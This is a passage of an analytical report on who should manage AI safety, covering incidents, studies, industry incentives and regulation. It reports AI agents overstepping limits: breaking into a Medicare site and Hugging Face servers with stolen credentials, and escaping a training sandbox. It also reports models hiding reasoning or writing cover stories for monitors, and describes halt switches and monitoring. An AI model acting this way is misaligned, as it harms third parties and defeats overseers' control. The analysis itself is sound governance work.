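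The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, though it based this on a review of its own records. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* considered the incident more important for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. The review found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks, but had not designed them for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether they were dealing with something new, so they did not consider the wider implications early.

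In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and admitted that it should have responded better. It also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local task force. The government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). One of them is to consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a set time, but accepting it did not create that duty. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

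No outside body could have found this incident by testing OpenAI's public products. Only OpenAI could search the internal records where it was found. To learn of such incidents, a regulator needs the developer's cooperation, or the legal power to make the developer search and report or to inspect the records itself.

### What happens when people use it

The company that builds an application holds the records of how customers use it, and often also trained the model. Weidinger and colleagues consider application developers best placed to test human interaction. But outsiders depend less on companies for this testing than for testing capabilities, because they can recruit people and watch them use a product.

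*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study led from the University of Oxford. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about everyday medical problems, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and four other doctors listed the conditions each might indicate. Participants had to say which conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

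When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

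The transcripts show that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. Users often gave the chatbots incomplete information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the problem, though in seven of those the user later supplied more symptoms.

Participants were also poor at choosing among the conditions the chatbots suggested. Each conversation produced an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which only 34 percent were correct. The chatbots were inconsistent too. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbots told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly recommended emergency care to the other.

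The technical problem was that the chatbots were sensitive to wording and mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and the human problem was that patients often do not know which symptoms matter. Doctors manage this by questioning the patient, a skill that a written medical exam does not measure. Chatbots sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20 percent. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people and poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

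The gap between 94.9 and 34.5 percent overstates how much the participants lowered accuracy. A chatbot working alone received a complete description written by doctors, which no patient at home has. The scoring also counted an answer as correct if any listed condition matched, which favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the study may have been easier than real life, since no participant was ill or frightened. All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to do better on medical tests but could not say whether their users would. A chatbot that asks better questions could close part of the gap, but testing this requires another study with people.

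A company with millions of medical conversations on its servers would still struggle to tell whether its chatbot had harmed patients. Its records contain what users typed and what the chatbot replied, but usually not whether users went to hospital or what the doctors found there. Health services have that information. To measure harm in actual use, someone has to connect the two sets of records, which raises privacy problems and requires either a law or the agreement of both the company and the health services.

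Users in the Oxford study were seeking advice, but in other cases a person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Uber gave safety drivers this job when it tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not planned for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, and Arizona for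 insufficient oversight of the tests.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, argues that a human backup is generally a poor safeguard. People who only watch a machine become complacent and lose track of what is happening around them, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Prosecutors nevertheless charged the driver with negligent homicide. The paper describes the driver's position as a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, because she absorbed the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

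The driver shares the blame, since an alert person might have braked in time. But Uber paired unfinished software with a job in which attention predictably fades, and Arizona's oversight was too weak to challenge the arrangement. A fix at any of these points could have saved Herzberg's life. Better software would have compensated for a distracted driver, closer supervision might have kept the driver's eyes on the road, and a stricter state might have refused to allow the tests in that form.

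Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them on a smaller scale that December. It sold the self-driving unit in 2020. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. We can learn little from a 2018 prototype about how driverless cars perform now, but the investigation is still a useful example of access to evidence. Uber held the software's records and the footage from inside the car, and the Safety Board had the legal power to demand such material, whereas Services Australia had to begin with what OpenAI offered to share.

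### What happens to institutions at scale

Weidinger and colleagues think that governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to test for systemic impact. These outsiders know particular fields such as public health or finance, may have access to public data, and have more reason than a company to keep monitoring the effects for years. But application developers hold the data on how people use their products, so outsiders may see a change in society without being able to connect it to a particular system.

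Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that affected millions of patients. American health systems used its risk scores to find patients with complex needs and select them for extra care. But the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was.

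Suppose Anna and Ben have equally severe diabetes. Anna sees a specialist regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. Ben's care costs $6,000 because he cannot easily get to a clinic. A program that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank Anna as needier than Ben even if it predicts both costs perfectly, so making the predictions more accurate would not help him.

In the United States, Ben's position was more common among Black patients, who had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues compared risk scores with medical histories for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the program rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Even equal spending did not mean equal health, because more of the money spent on Black patients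 went to things like emergency visits for complications of diabetes and high blood pressure. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The harm had a technical cause, the choice to predict cost, and a social cause, unequal access to care. Cost might have been a tolerable stand-in for illness if access had been equal. Because it was not, a health system that followed the program's scores gave less extra help to people who were already getting less care. A program that predicted a direct measure of illness would have carried much less of this inequality into decisions about who got help.

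According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers then took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they developed a version that predicted a combination of cost and chronic illness, and it reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. The 2019 figures therefore describe the original program, not hospital software today.

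This case suggests that access to data is only part of the problem. The manufacturer could evidently check for the bias once somebody showed it what to look for. Kroll and colleagues add that its developers were already worried about bias, but did not see that their choice of cost would introduce it. A regulator with the same records might have missed it too. Letting outsiders in helped because they asked whether patients with equal scores were equally ill.

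Correcting the program also required deciding what the extra help was for. An insurer trying to avoid large bills has a reason to look for expensive patients, while a public health service may want to reach the sickest. Weidinger and colleagues argue that every evaluation involves such judgements, and that thresholds for acceptable performance need to come from legitimate processes, such as democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected. The democratic deficit therefore also arises when an engineer chooses which data the program uses.

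Most systemic effects are harder to study than this one, which was large and recorded in medical data. For example, people suspected a link between social media and teenage eating disorders long before there was evidence for it, as Weidinger and colleagues mention. When an effect on each person is small and other causes are at work, even a careful evaluation can miss it. Weidinger and colleagues want companies to keep monitoring systems after release and to be able to suspend them, because no set of tests will cover everything.

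### Causes inside organisations

Tests of models, users and institutions do not explain why a company overlooked a danger or kept quiet about it. Kroll and colleagues look for explanations in earlier disasters in spaceflight, nuclear power, finance and other fields. They argue that these were not freak accidents, because people knew of the hazards beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They group the causes into six "unlearned lessons".

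| Unlearned lesson | What goes wrong | Earlier disaster | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Staff rely on bad assumptions, or nobody puts together what different teams know | The Challenger space shuttle | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Growth, profit and deadlines override other concerns | The Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
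| Permanent rush cultures | Managers sacrifice safety margins to save time | The submarine USS Scorpion | Companies invoke an "AI race" and sell trial versions as infrastructure |
| No bad news | Managers discourage warnings or bury them | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies send findings of harm to lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Parts that work as intended interact badly | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and on models that check other models |
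| Kick the can | Designers push responsibility onto operators and users | Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

The sequence of events is clearest at Silicon Valley Bank, where the risk department ran a test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, with rates rising, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The submarine USS Scorpion sank after the US Navy shortened its overhaul and dropped safety-critical work to return it to service sooner.

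Some of these lessons fit the AI cases well. The choice of cost in the health-care program was a failure to perceive a risk, and Uber's safety driver is one of the paper's own examples of kicking the can. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar trap for nurses, who may be blamed for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice once checking it becomes their job. The Medicare breach is harder to classify. At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email, perhaps because the company was reluctant to share bad news, or perhaps because its security team was working through a very large backlog. The published dates don't show which explanation is right. Only the company's internal correspondence could, and outsiders rarely see that unless an investigator or a court can demand it.

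Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics a formal role, but they cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues treated the dissent as a formality. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching Challenger in cold weather, and pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. Critics therefore need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. A company that grants these voluntarily can withdraw them when a deadline approaches, unless someone outside the company can hold it to the arrangement.

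Kroll and colleagues go further than their cases justify when they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself and treat AI as another component in a complex organisation. OpenAI's decision to run an agent without the usual safeguards was organisational, as they would expect. But after failing to get data from one government website, the agent broke into another without being asked to break into anything. Lessons from older industries can explain why a company left such an agent unsupervised, but not why the agent acted as it did.

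### How common these failures are

Kroll and colleagues chose "salient" failures and say their list is not exhaustive. Studying such cases is a reasonable way to find out how disasters can happen, but it cannot show how often they happen, because the sample leaves out organisations that had the same faults but no disaster. Kroll and colleagues also hold that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology industry. If so, finding these preconditions at a company that had an accident is weak evidence that they caused it.

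Finding a rush culture behind every accident is weak evidence that rushing caused the accidents. If 90 out of 100 companies rush their work and accidents strike five of the 100 at random, there is a 58 percent chance that all five rush. Someone who studied only those accidents would probably find a rush culture every time, even though rushing had made no difference. To measure the effect of rushing, a researcher would have to compare companies that rush with similar ones that do not, as Trist's colleagues compared matched coal faces in Durham. The paper includes no such comparison of AI developers.

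The AI cases also differ in how much they show about how often harm occurs. Bean's study had a control group and measured how often chatbot users gave wrong answers in ten invented scenarios, but not how often real patients come to harm. Obermeyer and colleagues measured a disparity across tens of thousands of patients, but in only one program. They considered that program typical of its industry, which is a reason to check others, but they did not measure how many are biased. The crash in Tempe was a single event, so it doesn't show how common such crashes are.

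OpenAI's "billions" of runs are not enough to calculate a rate for breaches like the Medicare one. A rate also requires the number of breaches, including any that the search failed to detect. Most runs may never have given an agent the chance to break into anything, in which case dividing by all of them would make the danger look far smaller than it was. The Australian inquiry noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable incidents elsewhere, and it judged that more were likely. Those incidents make the breach hard to dismiss as a fluke, but they don't establish how often such breaches occur.

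Under the mandatory reporting that Australia is considering, regulators would learn how many AI incidents companies had found. To know whether a change in that number came from a change in safety or in use, they would also need the total number of runs and uses, which developers and deployers hold.

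## Could AI developers manage safety on their own?

The best argument for leaving safety to AI developers is that they already have the access and control that anyone else would have to ask for. They hold the records, can watch a model during training, and can shut it down without waiting for a court or a vote. OpenAI used all of these advantages in the second half of 2026, after a series of incidents with its own agents.

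### OpenAI's pauses and halt system

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task.

OpenAI's response was expensive. In August it paused its largest training run. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for passing tests, on the newest models it planned to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system raised the computing cost of the work it covers by about 20 percent, and that OpenAI promised not to charge customers for the increase.

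On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the barriers around it and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirmed in late October that training had restarted without internet access.

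OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company handles a model in three stages, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so alignment and monitoring matter more. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI also has outside organizations test them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

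OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so they are not yet a working safeguard.

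Outsiders would have struggled to do much of this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives another example. A small group of employees used a model built for long tasks and saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

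### Where the developers' ability runs out

The switch's 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to use it. If staff spent most of the delay on 20 September working out what the agent was doing and whether it mattered, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI can speed up that assessment with better procedures and more staff on call, but it can't remove the need for judgement.

The larger weakness is that OpenAI strengthened its barriers after agents had crossed them. Learning from accidents works well when the accidents are small. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches did no serious harm as far as anyone knows, but the next failure could be worse.

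Monitoring may also become less reliable, partly because newer models write down less of their reasoning, or *chain of thought*. Sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a cover story for their monitors. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the field has no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

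These limits on ability apply to everyone, so they don't give regulators an advantage. A government cannot order a company to use a technique that nobody has invented. But outsiders can add a second examination by people who did not design the safeguards. OpenAI evidently saw the value of this, since it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to advise on the Hugging Face investigation, while two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, produced independent reports. Developers are therefore more capable than anyone else, but they still do better with outside help.

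### Why competing firms provide too little safety

A company that pays for safety bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. If its monitoring prevents a serious accident, the people who would have been hurt benefit, and so do its competitors, which avoid a public backlash against all AI companies. The company cannot charge either group for this protection. Economists expect markets to under-supply goods of this kind, and Krueger's "common good" argument about human extinction is an extreme case.

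In this example with invented numbers, firms A and B can each add monitoring at a cost of $10 million, including sales lost by releasing products later. Each firm's monitoring prevents accidents that would have cost $24 million on average: $6 million to the firm itself, $6 million to its rival and $12 million to the public. The table shows how much each party gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with when neither firm pays for monitoring.

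| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A +2, B +2, public +24 | A −4, B +6, public +12 |
| A does not pay | A +6, B −4, public +12 | A 0, B 0, public 0 |

If B pays, A gains $6 million by not paying and only $2 million by paying. If B does not pay, A loses $4 million by paying and nothing by not paying. A is therefore $4 million better off not paying, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Neither pays, although both firms and the public would be better off if both did, a situation known in game theory as the prisoner's dilemma.

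This result follows because monitoring costs a firm 10 and saves it only 6, so it holds even if nobody is reckless or ignorant of the danger. If monitoring saved the firm more than 10, the firm would buy it unprompted, which is why companies are quick to fix faults that drive customers away. The argument implies that firms will provide some safety, but too little. It can't be used to estimate how large the shortfall is in the actual industry.

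Events in 2026 fit the model in some respects. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused demands from the US Defense Department, which then stopped using the company's model, Claude, and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, so the two companies' terms may have differed less than the sequence suggests. The customer that punished Anthropic's refusal was a government, so public bodies can worsen a company's incentives as well as improve them.

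Customers also press developers to loosen safeguards that inconvenience them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic updated two of its models in September in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Reducing needless refusals can improve a model, but the people a refusal protects are often not customers and have no way to complain.

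Other events count against the simple model. OpenAI paused work in August, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), this looked like the top right cell of the table, with one firm pausing and the other not. But by 2 September Anthropic had paused some training too, and Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to appear more attuned to safety. Both were preparing to go public, which may have made a reputation for caution unusually valuable. The table also treats the decision as a single choice, but real companies can watch and respond to each other for years.

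However, a company's reputation benefits only from safety measures that people can see. A two-week pause gets news coverage, but investors and customers have a much harder time judging whether a company's monitoring works well. A company can therefore gain more from announcing a precaution than from maintaining it.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Companies have tried to reassure governments with public promises. For example, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 16 leading AI companies, most of which signed in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored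 every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

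Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them has the model and can remove its safeguards. The companies averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes average 17 percent.

Wang and colleagues scored only what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The scores can also overstate what companies did. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated images and audio, largely because many of them made no such products.

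All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, and no company met the one for helping citizens understand the technology. This roughly fits the under-supply argument, since companies did most where they benefited themselves. But some commitments were also vaguer or harder to document than others, which may explain part of this pattern. The researchers mainly faulted the arrangement itself for having no way to check whether the companies did what they said.

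METR's later *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared companies' own safety policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards, and 11 covered model weight security, the subject that companies documented worst in the White House study. But these policies are promises, so they are weak evidence of how well companies guard their weights.

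A newer index covers what companies would do if a model escaped. Guidelight AI Standards graded the published containment plans of five developers, and OpenAI came first with only three points out of five, according to the design company ZURB. It did best mostly because it had paused work and described its steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Meta showed no evidence of a plan. This index also depends on what companies publish, so a company with a good but unpublished plan would score badly.

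ZURB also gives a legal reason for the silence. A lawyer told the news site TechCrunch that if a company makes a very specific safety promise and breaks it, customers could accuse it of deceptive marketing. Wang and colleagues want commitments to be precise and open to public verification, but where commitments are voluntary, the law may give companies a reason to keep them vague.

### Why rivals may not be able to agree

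Both firms in the table would gain from a contract requiring each to pay for monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed something similar at a staff meeting in September, a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the companies might struggle to agree. Even if they did, the agreement might be illegal.

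American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among AI developers to release fewer or weaker products resembles a cartel holding back supply to raise prices, and a good motive does not necessarily excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a private association could not decide that its own trade was better off without it.

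The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The subscribers may well lose, since similar public statements are not the same as a deal, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even preliminary talks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

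Under a waiver, companies could use meetings about when to release their models to protect their profits, and outsiders would struggle to tell a safety delay from a commercial one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify that companies may share, for example, details of a dangerous fault, but it could not make them honour an agreement to slow down.

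Each company can still lawfully slow down on its own, which brings back the problem in the table, or the companies can jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for measures that the companies could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

### Employees as a check

If outsiders see little and rivals cannot agree, a company's own staff may be best placed to restrain it. They know what is happening, and a company that depends on scarce researchers can't easily ignore them. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

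On 24 November Mills reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge said they feared executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and noted that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

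Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what share of employees hold these views, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But the sources describe models that no outsider can examine, so their warnings are some of the best evidence the public has. The warnings also suggest that many employees do not trust their own influence to be enough.

A public dispute over the limits of that influence began in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, Chan reported.

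The three researchers dispute this account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and he says OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says that board members and senior executives knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the researchers, she had asked to have that access removed, then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press, and Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

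The published statements do not settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, some of which could help attackers. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they can't tell what conduct led to it. The three made this point in their letter to the company's oversight bodies. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company.

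OpenAI has acted on that last request. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. This counts against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. However, the assessors are there by invitation, and OpenAI can withdraw it.

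### Whether developers have the right to decide

Even if a developer had excellent tests, no competitors and contented staff, the democratic deficit would remain. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how many decisions one company can make for everyone else. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI set the risk thresholds, judged that Astra had reached the "critical" one for hacking ability, and decided to release the model broadly while initially limiting its strongest hacking functions to trusted testers. It has also said it is rewriting the framework.

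These decisions may all have been sensible, but the owners of hospitals, banks and government websites, who would suffer from a model that hacks, had no say in them. OpenAI also uses the same advisory group to settle internal disagreements about whether to publish an incident, as 日本時事新聞 notes, so the company has a lot of influence over which incidents the public can object to.

Customers who dislike an AI developer's choices about risk can go elsewhere, as they can with any manufacturer. This defence of letting developers manage safety works for a customer who wants a chatbot that refuses less, but not for Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A better defence is that elected governments know AI is risky and have largely left these decisions to companies, which might count as permission. But the White House commitments suggest that both sides expected the arrangement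 to be temporary, since the companies undertook to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Keeping the strongest models inside the companies would not solve this problem. Mills reports that some people favour this and would give outsiders access only through products for particular fields. It could reduce misuse by customers, but a few companies would use the most powerful AI themselves and decide who else benefits from it. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related objection about risk: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

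### What the companies ask of governments

The leading developers do not claim that they can manage safety alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for consistent rules on transparency and accountability for frontier developers, and for public institutions strong enough to test models before release. OpenAI also wants governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. To slow development, it proposes joint action by companies and "government interventions that shift incentives", and promises details later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also praised its chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. According to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI's “third phase” and IPO-day priorities*, Anthropic has argued that the world would benefit from an option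 to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

A company can be sincere in requesting a rule that it will not follow voluntarily, even though this may look hypocritical. In the table, a firm that pays for monitoring alone loses 4, while a law that makes both firms pay leaves each of them 2 better off than if neither paid. The firm therefore has good reason to lobby for the law while refusing to pay for monitoring alone.

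However, it is hard to tell whether a company's support for regulation is sincere. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that AI companies spent years stalling meaningful regulation and so created the race they now use as an excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes him telling Axios that "the race dynamic might not have escalated" if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A large company may also welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A company gives up almost nothing by supporting regulation in general, so its position on a specific bill that would delay its own next model is much better evidence of sincerity.

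### Liability, insurance and reputation

Some who accept the under-supply argument still see no need for a new regulator. In the table, most of the harm falls on others, but courts can make companies pay for the damage they cause. If a firm had to compensate the public in full, monitoring would save it another $12 million, for a net gain of $8 million whatever its rival did. Monitoring pays for itself once the firm expects to pay for more than a third of the public's losses.

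Liability is attractive because officials would not need to understand how a model works or predict which precautions will matter. It leaves those tasks to the company, which knows most. It also partly answers the question of who has the right to decide, because judges and juries would determine what counts as reasonable care.

Insurers could make some of that judgement before an accident happens. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if they exploded. An AI insurer would have a similar motive to check a developer's monitoring and to charge careless companies more. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, whereas severe AI accidents have been rare so far. Models also change so quickly that insurers may learn little about next year's losses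 from last year's.

Reputation works faster than either. Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after it refused the Pentagon's demands, which suggests that some consumers reward a company for a stand they approve of. But extra downloads are a weak incentive compared with a large government contract, and these followed a very public dispute rather than a quiet improvement in security.

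Liability is weakest for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Once the possible damage exceeds that amount, the threat of a lawsuit stops growing. To sue, victims must also know that they have been harmed and by whom. Services Australia, for example, could hardly have sued over the Medicare breach before OpenAI told it. Courts can make a company hand over records, but only after someone has enough evidence to start a case. When only the developer can see an incident, liability will therefore work properly only if the law also requires the developer to report it.

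## Could regulators manage safety on their own?

A duty to report incidents has little effect unless companies can be punished for ignoring it, and only a state can punish them. States can also demand evidence, ban products and set the same rules for everyone. These powers might seem to be enough for a state to manage safety by itself, as long as developers obey.

### What only a state can do

Under the EU AI Act, fines for the most serious breaches can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A rule that binds every firm also removes the competitive reason to skimp on safety. An elected government, unlike a developer, has a claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament.

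Drug regulation shows how well these powers can work. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence of safety was too thin. She withheld approval for more than a year while the company pressed her to hurry. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey had not known about this danger when she first objected, but she could still withhold approval because the company had to show that the drug was safe.

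Aviation regulators can also act after a product is in use. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, authorities around the world grounded the plane. The American authority kept it grounded for 20 months, at enormous cost to Boeing.

### Knowing what to ask for

A regulator with the FDA's powers would still know far less about an AI model than its developer does. A legal right to demand records only partly closes this gap, because officials have to know what to ask for. For example, Services Australia could not have demanded the log of a breach it had not noticed.

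Companies also decide what to measure, and a company that must disclose bad results may prefer not to look for them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of a New York law on hiring software, describes this "deliberate ignorance" as a familiar problem in other fields. Firms may also publish only the findings that suit them. In air-quality monitoring, researchers have found both regulated firms and their outside auditors reporting false data.

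*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that officials often have to choose a policy without the facts they need to compare the options. It also warns that broad access to AI systems may conflict with security. A regulator that held copies of every frontier model's weights would know more, but it would also be an attractive target for thieves.

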